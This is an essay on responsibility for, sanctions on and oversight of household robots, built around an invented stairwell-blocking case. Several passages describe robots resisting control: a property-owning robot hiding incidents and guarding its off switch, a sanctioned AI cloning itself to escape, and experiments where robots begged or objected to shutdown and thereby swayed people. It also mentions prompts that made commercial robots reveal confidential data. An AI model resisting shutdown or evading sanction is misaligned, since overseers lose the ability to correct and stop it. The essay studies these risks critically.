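Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that these requirements are stricter than the ones people apply to each other. She builds on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that being responsible means being a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, anyone who is a fitting target belongs to the moral community. Gogoshin asks what prompts these reactions in practice.

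Gogoshin bases responsibility on behaviour. We cannot see other people's motives, and we rarely ask about them when somebody does the right thing. A man who helps a neighbour only to impress onlookers gets the same thanks as one who cares about her. Blame and praise also work largely by conditioning. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, he already knows the moral reason for keeping promises. His friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant experience to avoid next time. In this sense, Gogoshin says, people program one another. She concludes that responsibility requires only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms, and that a robot with this capacity would be a responsible member of the community, even with no inner life. She does not claim that it would therefore have the rights of a person.

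The argument is weakest where it infers what people care about from what they can see. Gogoshin accepts that we look into motives more closely after wrongdoing, which is when blame matters. If a man shoves a woman on the stairs, witnesses are furious until they learn that he was pushing her clear of a falling bookcase. People's reactions do respond to motives, even though people often misjudge them.

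Gogoshin's test also implies, strangely, that the more regularly the stairwell robot blocks people, the less responsible it is. The robot blocked the visitor in most of the invented replays, so it does not follow the norm reliably. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible, and the same would have to be true of the robot. A robot that passed the test would seldom give anyone a reason to blame it.

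Even then, blaming the robot might be pointless. Gogoshin admits that robots cannot feel guilt or suffer from condemnation, and she discusses the worry that blaming them turns them into scapegoats. She replies that a robot could be responsible even if it were never an appropriate target of active blame. This defends the theory but does very little for the mother. A designer could make the robot hang its head and apologise, which might comfort her, but the apology would be worth something only if the robot also stopped blocking people. It could do harm if it satisfied her so much that she never asked what the manufacturer had done.

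### Electronic persons

A robot that cannot deserve blame might still be legally required to pay for damage it causes. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament noted that robots could not be liable under existing law and said that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. For the long run, it asked the Commission to explore giving at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This status was meant for compensation rather than criminal punishment, and it came last on Parliament's list of options, after insurance and compensation funds.

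Experts in AI and robotics criticised the idea of giving robots legal status in an open letter. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised the main objection in 2017, that a robot's legal status could shield humans who ought to be liable. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) summarise this objection in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*.

How well the shield works depends on whether the robot's duty replaces human liability or adds to it. Suppose the mother from the previous section has lost €50,000 and the robot has a fund of €10,000. If only the robot is liable, she cannot recover the other €40,000, however careless the manufacturer was. If the manufacturer and the buyers remain liable as well, she can collect from the fund first and then claim the remaining €40,000 from them. Under the same resolution, the law should not limit damages for personal injury merely because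 a non-human agent caused it. That protects the size of her claim but does not help her collect it from a robot that has no money.

Supporters of electronic personhood point out that companies are legal persons too, but a company has managers who can read a judgment and change how it works, and it usually has income. A household robot has only the money people set aside for it, and compulsory insurance could provide that money without making the robot a person. The Commission left electronic personhood out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the 2024 product liability directive makes businesses liable.

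A criminal conviction would be harder to justify than a duty to pay. *‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024) argues that some advanced AI agents could plausibly meet both the physical and the mental requirements of a crime, but that the principle of culpability is still an obstacle to convicting them. Pure retributivists treat culpability as the only justification for punishment. Others also accept aims such as deterrence, but do not allow a punishment to exceed the offender's culpability. If a robot has no culpability, neither view permits punishing it.

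### Personhood in separate pieces

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because it is useful. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, think the debate goes wrong by asking whether an AI really is a person. A society can grant an AI some of these rights and responsibilities without the others. For example, a housing cooperative could require a robot to have a registered identity and its own insurance without deciding whether it is conscious or giving it a vote at the annual meeting.

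Ships are their main precedent for responsibilities. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, the injured party can sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, a court can have it sold to pay the claim. For rights, they cite the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor to whom they owe care, and the law gave that relationship legal form without anyone having to claim that the river was conscious.

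The argument for legal personhood is strongest for software that has no owner, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its creator dies. The stairwell robot, however, has three keepers whose names are on the doorbell and a manufacturer that sends it updates. Leibo and colleagues reply that owners may escape liability by arguing that they could not foresee what their AI would do. That is a real problem, but strict liability or a reversed burden of proof would solve it without creating a new kind of legal person. The proposal would matter more if the keepers had died, the manufacturer had gone bankrupt and the robot was still patrolling the stairs.

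One of their solutions also brings back the shield against liability. Under Roman law, an owner could give an enslaved person a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to its value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which an AI must have registered capital or insurance. If the required amount were only a minimum, it would help the mother, but if it also capped liability, as in Rome, it would protect the buyers at her expense. They also set aside the companies that supply base models, assuming that other rules already hold those companies to account. In the stairwell case, this leaves out one side of the dispute.

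### Retraining, restriction, deletion and removal

Leibo and colleagues list four things a sanction can do: deter others, satisfy the desire for retribution, take a faulty machine out of use, and reform it. The last two make sense for a robot. Deterrence is more doubtful, because a threat works only on something that predicts the penalty and tries to avoid it. The stairwell robot learns from rewards it has already received, and information about what happened to it won't reach robots in other buildings. The manufacturer can change those robots' behaviour with an update, but an update doesn't rely on the threat of a penalty.

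Designers could build a robot that does have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AIs that own property could be deterred by the threat of losing it. In a home, this would be risky, because a robot that worked to protect its savings or memory would have a reason to hide the courier incident and keep people away from the off switch.

Punishment is usually a burden imposed on an offender *because of* an offence, partly to express disapproval, while repair aims only to make the machine work properly. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether it would be sensible to do the same thing to an identical robot that had not hurt anybody yet. If it would, the action is repair, because it is good maintenance to fix a robot before it causes an accident, whereas it is unjust to punish a person before they commit a crime.

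| Measure | In the stairwell case | Main drawback | Punishment or repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The buyers or the manufacturer teach the robot to step back | The correction may spread too far, or not far enough | Repair |
| Restriction | The buyers keep it off the stairs | The household loses some help | A precaution while repair is under way, or instead of it |
| Memory deletion | The buyers erase what it has stored about strangers | Useful memories and evidence may disappear | Repair, if those memories cause the blocking |
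| Removal | The robot leaves the building | People lose a helper or companion | Protection for residents, and possibly a punishment for the buyers |

Retraining can look like punishment, and engineers sometimes use that word for a negative reward. In the earlier worked example, one correction over the courier, counted as a reward of 0, lowered the estimate *Q* for blocking the mother from 0.39 to 0.27. If the software had counted a harsher scolding as −1, each of the three weights involved would have changed by:

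0.1 × (−1 − 0.59) ≈ −0.16

The mother's figure would have fallen to 0.07 and the thief's to 0.31, just above the updated threshold of 0.3. The harsher scolding makes a larger change in the same calculation. An engineer could produce the same result by typing in the new weights, and as far as anyone can tell, the robot does not suffer from the scolding.

Deleting stored notes would not undo a habit that praise has built into the parameters. The buyers should also save a copy before deleting anything, in case an investigator wants to replay the accident. But copies can also undermine a sanction. Leibo and colleagues warn that a sanctioned AI agent might clone itself and continue under a new identity. A home robot probably can't do that, but its owners could load the old training into a replacement body. If the cooperative removes the robot because of a habit, it should make sure its replacement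 doesn't have the same habit.

The burden of deleting or removing a robot falls mostly on people. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their Packbots names and battlefield promotions, and some risked their lives to protect them, although they knew the machines could not suffer. Children may take the loss of a robot harder. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions to the shutdown of Moxie, a foot-tall companion robot with the voice of a boy of about eight, which stopped working when its manufacturer failed. The researchers showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked open questions about who was responsible for the suffering. Participants most often named the company, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. Democrats tended to stress the company's failures, and Republicans the parents' judgement.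 Participants were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have had to continue, and many were unsure.

These adults were watching other people's children, and Moxie had not hurt anyone. They might have judged differently if it had been removed for injuring a visitor. Some of their suggestions could also help in that case, such as a gradual phase-out and a counsellor for the child. If a child in the cooperative loved the stairwell robot, keeping it inside the flat might protect visitors just as well and spare the child the loss.

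### Whom people blame

Lima and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 3,315 American participants recruited online. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human that committed a harmful act in medicine or war, either under supervision or fully autonomously. They rated how responsible the agent was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of what it was doing, on a four-point scale, apparently from 0 to 3.

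| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted a fair amount of punishment for machines they considered barely aware of their actions. Yet on average they did not expect punishment to deter the machine or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting machines own assets that could pay for damage. They did think machines could learn from their mistakes. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines in order to reform them, but their data give this little support. The desire for punishment was correlated with belief in deterrence (0.34) but not with belief in reform (−0.02).

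A smaller sample of 244, chosen to match the population, gave similar results. But the cases were imaginary, none took place in a home, and many participants didn't want the machine punished at all. Participants also held manufacturers, supervisors and others responsible, but they rated each party separately, so they never had to choose between blaming the robot and blaming its maker. The study therefore can't show whether an electronic person would make people less angry at a company.

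How a designer presents a robot can affect whom people blame. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one robot either a single identity or two, called Ping and Pong. In one two-identity version, Ping and Pong shared the whole body. In the other, Ping had the head and Pong had the gripper, with a speaker at the wrist for Pong's voice. Participants sorted blocks beside the robot, which dropped one on purpose. They also built a pattern with the robot, which swept the pattern off the table. The analysis covers 36 people recruited on a university campus, 12 for each of the three versions.

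After the sorting task, eight of the 12 people who met the divided robot blamed Pong alone, while eight of the 12 who met the shared version blamed both. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The pattern task results leaned the same way, but chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.29). Eight out of 12 is a very rough estimate, compatible with a true share of about 35% to 90%. All 12 people who met the robot with one identity blamed it for both mistakes, but their only other option was "neither". Participants had no option to blame the researchers, who had planned the mistakes.

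Moore and colleagues suggest that designers could give the tasks most likely to fail to a separate persona, so that users keep trusting the rest of the robot. This use of the finding is worrying for accountability, because a manufacturer could give its robot a clumsy "guard" persona and shift the blame for failures on the stairs to that persona, even though the same company built and updated every part of the machine.

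People may also blame the wrong person. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that robots designed to seem female or childlike can strengthen expectations about who should look after others. If such a robot makes a mistake, people may blame a woman nearby for not helping it but praise a man who does. Their argument is philosophical and draws on other researchers' experiments; they tested no participants themselves. In the stairwell case, their argument is a reason to check whether residents blame one buyer more than the other two just because they expected her to mind the robot.

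None of the participants in these studies had trained the robot they were judging. The three buyers might make excuses for theirs, as parents sometimes do for their children, or feel that its mistakes were their own. Stedtler and Leventi cite research suggesting that closeness between two people who work together affects how they assign responsibility, and 14 months of shared routine with a robot could have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by letting people teach a robot for several weeks, having it make a mistake based on those lessons, and then asking them who was to blame, with the robot, its manufacturer and themselves among the possible answers.

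## Who should oversee the robot

Oversight is the power and duty to watch a robot, limit what it may do or learn, stop it, and review what it did. In the stairwell case, the three buyers had most of that power, but nobody had accepted the duty.

### Meaningful human control

Companies and armies often promise to keep a human "in the loop", but this can mean very little. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that an operator may see only part of the situation, have little time to decide, and gradually come to accept whatever the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention an operator whose only task is to press a button when a light goes on.

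They propose two conditions for meaningful control. They write mainly about autonomous weapons, but they think the idea applies to other robots too.

Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Good results so far do not prove that it does. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. So the test has to cover situations that have not happened yet. For the stairwell robot, it might look like this:

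1. If a man on the stairs were stealing a parcel, the robot would block him.
2. If he were not stealing it, the robot would let him pass.

In the earlier worked example, the robot meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the courier shares three of the thief's four features. Anyone who had only seen it stop the thief would think it worked properly. The robot's behaviour should also change when people's reasons change. If the residents voted against stopping anyone on the stairs, somebody would have to teach the robot that rule or keep it indoors.

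The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has meaningful control in this situation, even though no misuse is intended. The stairwell case could easily be similar if the engineers know that the effects of praise spread to similar situations but assume that households will watch their robots, while the buyers accept that the robot is theirs to manage but believe it has learned to stop thieves.

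Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the theory is deliberately vague about how much the responsible person must understand, so that it can fit different settings. Someone overseeing a robot on a staircase would need only a rough idea of how praise spreads and what an update can change, which a manufacturer could explain on one page. She would not need to read the robot's parameters.

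### Whose reasons count on a shared staircase

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a robot can be under meaningful human control and still behave badly. If the buyers enjoyed seeing strangers stopped, a robot that reliably stopped them would be tracking the buyers' reasons, even though the visiting mother broke her wrist. The theory does not settle whose reasons a system should follow. They could be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the user's.

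In Kozlovski's example, a passenger wants his self-driving car to get him home in time for a football match. He may not mind if it skips a stop sign that drivers often ignore, but the car should obey the sign anyway. Similarly, the buyers' wish to catch parcel thieves should not outweigh a visitor's interest in walking upstairs unhindered, because she bears the risk of a mistake, gains almost nothing from the robot and had no part in training it.

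Other conflicts have no obvious winner. Suppose the robot carries an elderly resident's shopping each morning and takes up half the staircase while parents are leaving with prams. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to single out one best option, even after careful weighing. When they don't, better software cannot settle the question, so the residents have to choose a rule, such as no robot on the stairs before nine. If they never decide, a robot that learns from approval will favour the three people in the building who praise it most.

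### The trainers as overseers

The buyers are well qualified to oversee the robot. They know what they praised and why, which no log records. They see the robot every day, so they would notice if it began to linger on the landing after an update, whereas an outsider would need weeks to learn its habits. They can also act at once, without paying anyone, by shutting a door.

The companions are also judging their own work. If the robot stops a courier, admitting the problem means admitting that they taught it badly, and perhaps that they owe somebody money. Daily contact can even make them less attentive, because they may not notice a habit that grows a little each week. The buyers in the stairwell case also liked seeing the robot block a thief, so they had little reason to look for mistakes in that behavior.

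People who are attached to a robot may watch it more closely, as a devoted owner is often the first to see that a dog is limping. But they may also be slow to restrict it or to erase what it has learned. Several related experiments have measured how readily people switch a robot off.

### Experiments on switching robots off

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the puzzle game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. The robot gave either good or poor advice, in either a polite or a pushy manner. Participants had read that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came to switch it off, the experimenter made the robot beg to stay on, and its speech slowed down as the participant turned the dial.

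All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Those who had played with a clever, polite robot took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for those whose robot was neither. The groups had only eight to 11 members each, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care in interpreting the results.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A voice then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot objected, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off took an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one.

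*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) built on this design but sharpened the conflict. The experimenter told participants at the start to turn the robot off at the end, and the robot then asked them not to. A third of the 106 participants left it on. Participants were more likely to do so if they had positive attitudes towards robots or felt tense about the request.

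| Study | Human instruction | Robot's reaction | People who left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off | Begged | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You may switch it off | Objected | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You may switch it off | Silent | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off | Asked to stay on | 33% of 106 |

The studies used different tasks and instructions, so the table does not show why everyone obeyed in 2007 and a third did not in the latest study. The comparison within the Horstmann experiment is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to hear the robot's objection or not. A chatty, joking robot was more likeable than a businesslike one, and people who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards, but its friendliness made no significant difference to whether they switched it off. The objection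 did make them less likely to switch it off, and a manufacturer could remove that obstacle by never building a robot that objects to being switched off.

People read meaning into a shutdown even when the robot cannot speak. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial arm that seemed to follow their work. When its motors all cut out at once, most described it as having died, but when it first folded up slowly, most said it had gone to sleep. A gentler shutdown might therefore make overseers less reluctant to turn a robot off, though the experiment did not test that.

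Reluctance also has limits. When told to strike a robot, most participants in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* hesitated for less than 25 seconds before getting up to do it. Most did not protest, though three refused.

None of these experiments lasted longer than a short laboratory visit, so applying them to 14 months of living together is guesswork. There is some evidence that attachment lasts. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a children's reading robot after the children had outgrown it, and continued to charge and display it. Oberlender and Erel cite interviews in which owners called a robot's repair "treatment" or "hospitalization". But keeping an old robot on a shelf is harmless, and is little evidence of whether those families would have restricted a dangerous one.

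Familiarity might also make the off switch easier to use. A household that turns its robot off every night knows that it starts up again in the morning, and after a year its pleas might sound like any other phrase it produces. In the Horstmann experiment, people who had heard the robot talk about its feelings took 6.2 seconds to switch it off when it objected, compared with 14.4 seconds for people who had heard only businesslike remarks.

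Oversight also seldom depends on whether someone switches the robot off within a few seconds. The buyers had weeks to act on the complaint. They had to decide whether to believe the courier, keep the robot indoors and perhaps erase a year of teaching, which was difficult, and none of these experiments measured decisions like these. A better test would give households a robot for several months, send them a complaint about it, and record how many restrict it and how soon.

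### The moral crumple zone

Appointing an overseer can also make accountability worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little power to prevent the failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

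One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in a situation they had hardly practised. They made serious mistakes, but focusing on those mistakes overlooks the people who designed a system that handed over control when flying was most difficult.

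In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Kozlovski argues that a company meets the tracing condition only if the safety driver it names as responsible has suitable training and the system makes it technically possible for her to act.

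After the accident, the cooperative might ask a retired resident to look after the robot's training and put her name on a notice by the front door. She would work with it on Thursday afternoons, but she could not refuse an update, would not know what the buyers praise in their flat, and would be asleep when they send it out at six in the morning. If it blocked somebody, people would blame her. The cooperative should name her only if it also gives her the authority to keep the robot off the stairs and the information she needs to use that authority.

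The three buyers cannot claim to be in her position, because they decided every day whether the robot went out.

How much control a remote operator has depends on the job. A 1X expert who steers a NEO through a chore chooses its movements, within the limits of what the cameras show. An employee who monitors 20 robots that move on their own has much less control. If she gives each screen equal attention, there is a 5% chance that she is watching a given robot when it steps in front of somebody, and even then she would have perhaps a second to react. The duty roster would still list her as the person in charge. Her employer may have to pay the damages, but it could also dismiss her and tell the public it had dealt with the problem.

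Sometimes the opposite happens and nobody can identify the operator. Albert Luk, a Hong Kong barrister, warned in The Standard that an anonymous person could control a robot from another country, which would make an investigation almost impossible. Both problems become smaller if the company must answer publicly for whoever operates the robot and keep a record of each operator.

### Four arrangements for the stairwell

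The cooperative could leave oversight to the trainers, hire an independent reviewer, elect a residents' committee or rely on the manufacturer to watch remotely.

| Overseer | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers alone | Know what they taught, but not how far it spread | None | Minutes | Records can stay in the flat | Almost nothing |
| Independent reviewer | Knows robots, but has to learn about the building | High, if the buyers do not choose the reviewer | Days or weeks | One outsider sees household records | Highest |
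| Residents' committee | Knows the stairs and hears the gossip | Moderate, since members are neighbours | Days, unless one member can act alone | Neighbours may learn about life in the flat | A few evenings |
| Manufacturer, remotely | Knows the software and robots in other buildings | Low where its own design is at fault | Seconds to days | Pictures and sound may leave the building | Low for residents |

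The cooperative in effect left oversight to the trainers, and the result was a broken wrist. That arrangement might work for a robot that never leaves the flat, where most of the people at risk are the trainers themselves.

An independent reviewer would have taken the courier's complaint seriously, having no reason to defend the training. Many shared buildings already pay outsiders to inspect their lifts, but a robot, unlike a lift, can learn new habits between inspections. Frequent visits would be expensive. If each cost $300, four a year would cost $1,200. The earlier example put the expected loss from falls at $780 a year for a robot that wrongly blocks one stranger in a hundred, so the visits would cost more than the falls even if they prevented every one. It makes more sense to call in a reviewer after an injury or a disputed complaint.

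People designing committees to oversee the robot can easily forget the option of keeping it in the flat. In the same example, this would cost the buyers only $200 a year in lost convenience. If overseeing the robot on the stairs costs more than that, it should stay in the flat.

A residents' committee knows things that neither an expert nor a log can supply, such as which neighbour is unsteady on her feet and when the couriers come. It also represents most of the people who meet the robot. But its members live beside the buyers and may prefer to let a small matter drop. The majority may also be wrong. If parcel thefts have made everyone angry, 40 residents could vote for a robot that stops strangers. The courier and the visiting mother whom the robot stopped have no vote.

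The manufacturer can spot problems that span many households. In the earlier example of 20,000 robots, about 40 households had taught theirs to obstruct people, and only the company could notice that the complaints had something in common. It could then restrict all of those households' robots within hours. But it is hard for the company to tell remotely whether a robot obstructed a thief or a courier. The company also has mixed motives, because evidence that it knew about a danger can help injured people sue it for failing to warn. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that it does not investigate very thoroughly.

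Remote monitoring is the worst of the four for privacy. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that mobile robots can record much more than a fixed camera or microphone, and that these recordings may be used to train future models without the consent of the people recorded. They also report that researchers have used simple prompts to get commercial robots to reveal confidential information. A manufacturer can learn a lot from less intrusive data, such as a count of how often each robot moved into somebody's path.

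A combination of overseers would suit this building better than any one alone. The buyers would keep watching the robot day to day. One resident from outside their household would receive complaints and could order the robot off the stairs the same day, without calling a meeting. The committee would decide whether and on what terms it could return, after asking the manufacturer what it knew. Under this arrangement, the resident in charge would have kept the robot indoors after the courier's complaint, well before the update arrived, provided that they were at home and willing to upset three neighbours. A deputy would help when the resident is away, and a written rule that every complaint means a pause would help if the resident is reluctant to act.

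### What bystanders are owed

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a street in Pittsburgh when a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. The traffic lights were about to change. She described the incident publicly, and the University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots. Her complaint worked because it drew attention online and because a known institution had allowed the robots onto its campus. A courier who meets a robot on a private staircase has neither advantage, so the people who let a robot into a shared space should provide a few things in advance.

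People should know the robot is there before they meet it. A sign at the entrance could say that it has cameras and learns from people's reactions, and explain how to make it stop. European data protection law may already require part of this. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street could not rely on the exemption for purely household activities. A robot that films a shared staircase probably falls outside that exemption too, in which case its keepers have to tell people about the recording.

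The sign and the robot should also give the name and telephone number of a person who can stop it. Someone facing a 30 kg machine on a landing needs more than "the manufacturer" or "the management". The named person must have real authority over the robot. Otherwise the cooperative has only created another moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for something they have little control over.

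Complaints should go to someone other than the trainers, and visitors should be able to make them as easily as residents. The overseer should tell each complainant what the investigation found and what changed as a result.

Residents should also have a say in whether the robot stays. Housing cooperatives already make rules about dogs, bicycles and noise in common areas, and could extend them to robots without waiting for a new law. Hong Kong's innovation bureau told The Standard that no legislation there deals specifically with the use of robots. Francis Fong, the technology federation's honorary president, wants rules that depend on a robot's power, speed and autonomy. A building could likewise let a small toy robot roam freely and require permission for any robot heavy enough to knock a person over.

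Some cities have restricted delivery robots on their pavements. In December 2017, San Francisco limited companies to three robots each and nine in the whole city, confined them to areas with few pedestrians, set a top speed of three miles an hour and required a human operator within 30 feet. Toronto banned such robots from its pavements in 2021, after disability advocates warned that they would obstruct people. Although these rules apply to businesses on public land, they show that a community can admit robots a few at a time, under conditions, or refuse them altogether.

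Camera rules in apartment buildings are a closer precedent. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case from a Romanian block whose owners' association had installed cameras in the common areas over one resident's objection. The court held that EU law does not require everyone's consent if the cameras serve a legitimate interest, are necessary for it, and do not intrude too far on people's rights. The association had first tried an entry system with intercoms and magnetic cards. A cooperative that wants a robot to guard parcels would be in a weaker position if it had never tried a locked parcel box.

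The cooperative could model the committee on a research ethics board. In the United States, a board that reviews federally funded research on people needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. A researcher with a stake in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the decision. The cooperative could apply this rule to the buyers, since the committee needs their knowledge of the robot but they have too much at stake to vote. The outside member could be someone who regularly delivers to the building.

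A bystander on the stairs also has little protection by comparison. Every participant in the Horstmann experiment gave written consent before spending ten minutes with a small robot in a laboratory, and the experimenters explained the study afterwards. The visiting mother met a much heavier robot without giving consent or receiving an explanation. A cooperative cannot collect signatures from everyone who rings the bell, and giving each visitor a veto would be unworkable. It can offer a route that avoids the robot, or keep the robot indoors when someone asks. It can also let its permission expire after six months or a major update, so that the buyers have to reapply and explain any complaints they have received.

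## What overseers must be able to do while the robot keeps learning

Letting the robot's permission expire every six months helps only if somebody can find out, before renewing it, what the robot has learned in that time. Between renewals, the resident in charge also has to be able to rule out some behaviour altogether, check new lessons, stop the robot, and find out afterwards what went wrong. The manufacturer has to build in most of these controls, because a household cannot add them later.

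### Limits that training cannot change

In a robot with fixed limits, the model that learns from people sends every motor command through a much simpler program called the safety controller. This program caps speed and force and blocks any movement into a forbidden area, and it stays the same even when praise changes the model.

Speed limits work well because a moving robot's energy grows with the square of its speed:

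*E* = ½ × *m* × *v*²

A 30 kg robot walking at 1 metre per second has 15 joules of kinetic energy, and at 0.3 metres per second it has only about 1.4. But a speed limit does little about falls. If the robot topples down a staircase, each metre it drops adds about 290 joules, nearly 20 times the energy of the faster walk.

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will require fixed limits for the machines it covers. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

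Limits on force and speed would not have prevented the stairwell accident, because the robot only stood in the mother's way. A movement space that ended at the flat's front door would have prevented it. A fixed rule that the robot must back away from anyone it meets on stairs might also have prevented it, but such a rule works only if the robot recognises both the person and the stairs, and its vision software can get either wrong.

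What the control system should allow also depends on how the manufacturer defines the robot's task. If the task is housework, stopping people falls outside it, and the system should never have allowed the robot to do that. A definition as broad as "assisting the household" would cover almost anything the robot did.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess, before the sale, the hazards they can foresee as part of the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. They must first try to design a hazard out, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. A manufacturer that knew how praise spreads could not just put a warning in the manual if it could have kept the robot from learning to obstruct people.

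### Tests with people who did not train it

The buyers make poor test subjects because the robot already recognizes their faces. Strangers are better, especially if the testers change one thing about the scene at a time.

Each of the thief's four features in the earlier worked example can be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible scenes. After three praises, the robot would treat them as follows:

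| Features present | Number of scenes | *Q* for blocking | Blocks before the update (threshold 0.5) | Blocks after the update (threshold 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 0.39 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

The robot blocks people in five of the 16 scenes before the update and in 11 after it. Even the scene with all four features might not involve a thief, since a visitor taking a parcel to the post office would look the same.

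Nobody can make such a table for a real robot, so testers have to guess which differences matter and try the robot with parcels, walking sticks, prams and wheelchairs, and in poor light.

They also need a lot of tests to rule out a rare fault. To be 95% confident that the robot wrongly blocks fewer than one stranger in a hundred, they need about 299 encounters without a mistake:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

At two minutes each, 300 runs on the stairs would take ten hours. A simulation could do the same number overnight, but Perlo and colleagues point to a "reality gap", in which models trained purely in simulation often fail to behave as intended in the physical world. A simulated staircase may likewise hide faults that a real one would expose. Perlo and colleagues also argue that continuous learning undermines existing ways of testing robots. A certificate describes the robot on the day of the test,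 and its behaviour may change when the household teaches it something new.

### Checking a lesson before it takes effect

A manufacturer can separate learning from acting. During the day, the robot runs a fixed version of its software and only records the lessons people give it. At night, the robot applies those lessons to a copy of the software and runs the copy through a set of test scenes. If the copy passes, it takes over in the morning, unless it behaves differently towards people, in which case the resident in charge must approve the change first.

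This could have caught the problem in the stairwell case, but only just. In the worked example, a test with a courier would have allowed the first two praises and blocked the third. A better check would also report estimates that are rising towards the threshold.

The robot should apply some lessons immediately, such as moving aside when a resident says it is in her way. A sensible rule is to let restrictions take effect at once and hold back lessons that give the robot more freedom. This rule can still cause harm, because a robot scolded for approaching an elderly resident might stay away when she has fallen and needs help.

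The check has to cover stored notes as well as parameters, and manufacturers' updates need the same check. An update that is nearly harmless on an untrained robot, as in the invented replay, may still harm one that a household has trained, so the test has to run on the household's own robot. The robot can send the manufacturer only the number of blocks, without pictures from the home.

The robot should keep the previous version so that the buyers can go back to it. The buyers should install security fixes immediately, without waiting for the tests, because leaving a known hole open for a week could let a stranger take control of the robot. They should then keep the robot off the stairs until it passes the tests. The Machinery Regulation helps a little by requiring that the machine be able to show at any time which safety-relevant software it is running, and that it collect evidence of any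 change to its software or configuration.

### Permissions in stages

A new driver practises with an instructor before driving alone, and a cooperative could admit a robot in much the same way.

| Stage | Where the robot may go | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flat, with a trainer in the room | It passes the manufacturer's test scenes |
| 2 | The flat, alone | A month without anyone having to stop it |
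| 3 | The stairs, with a trainer beside it | It passes tests with people it has never met |
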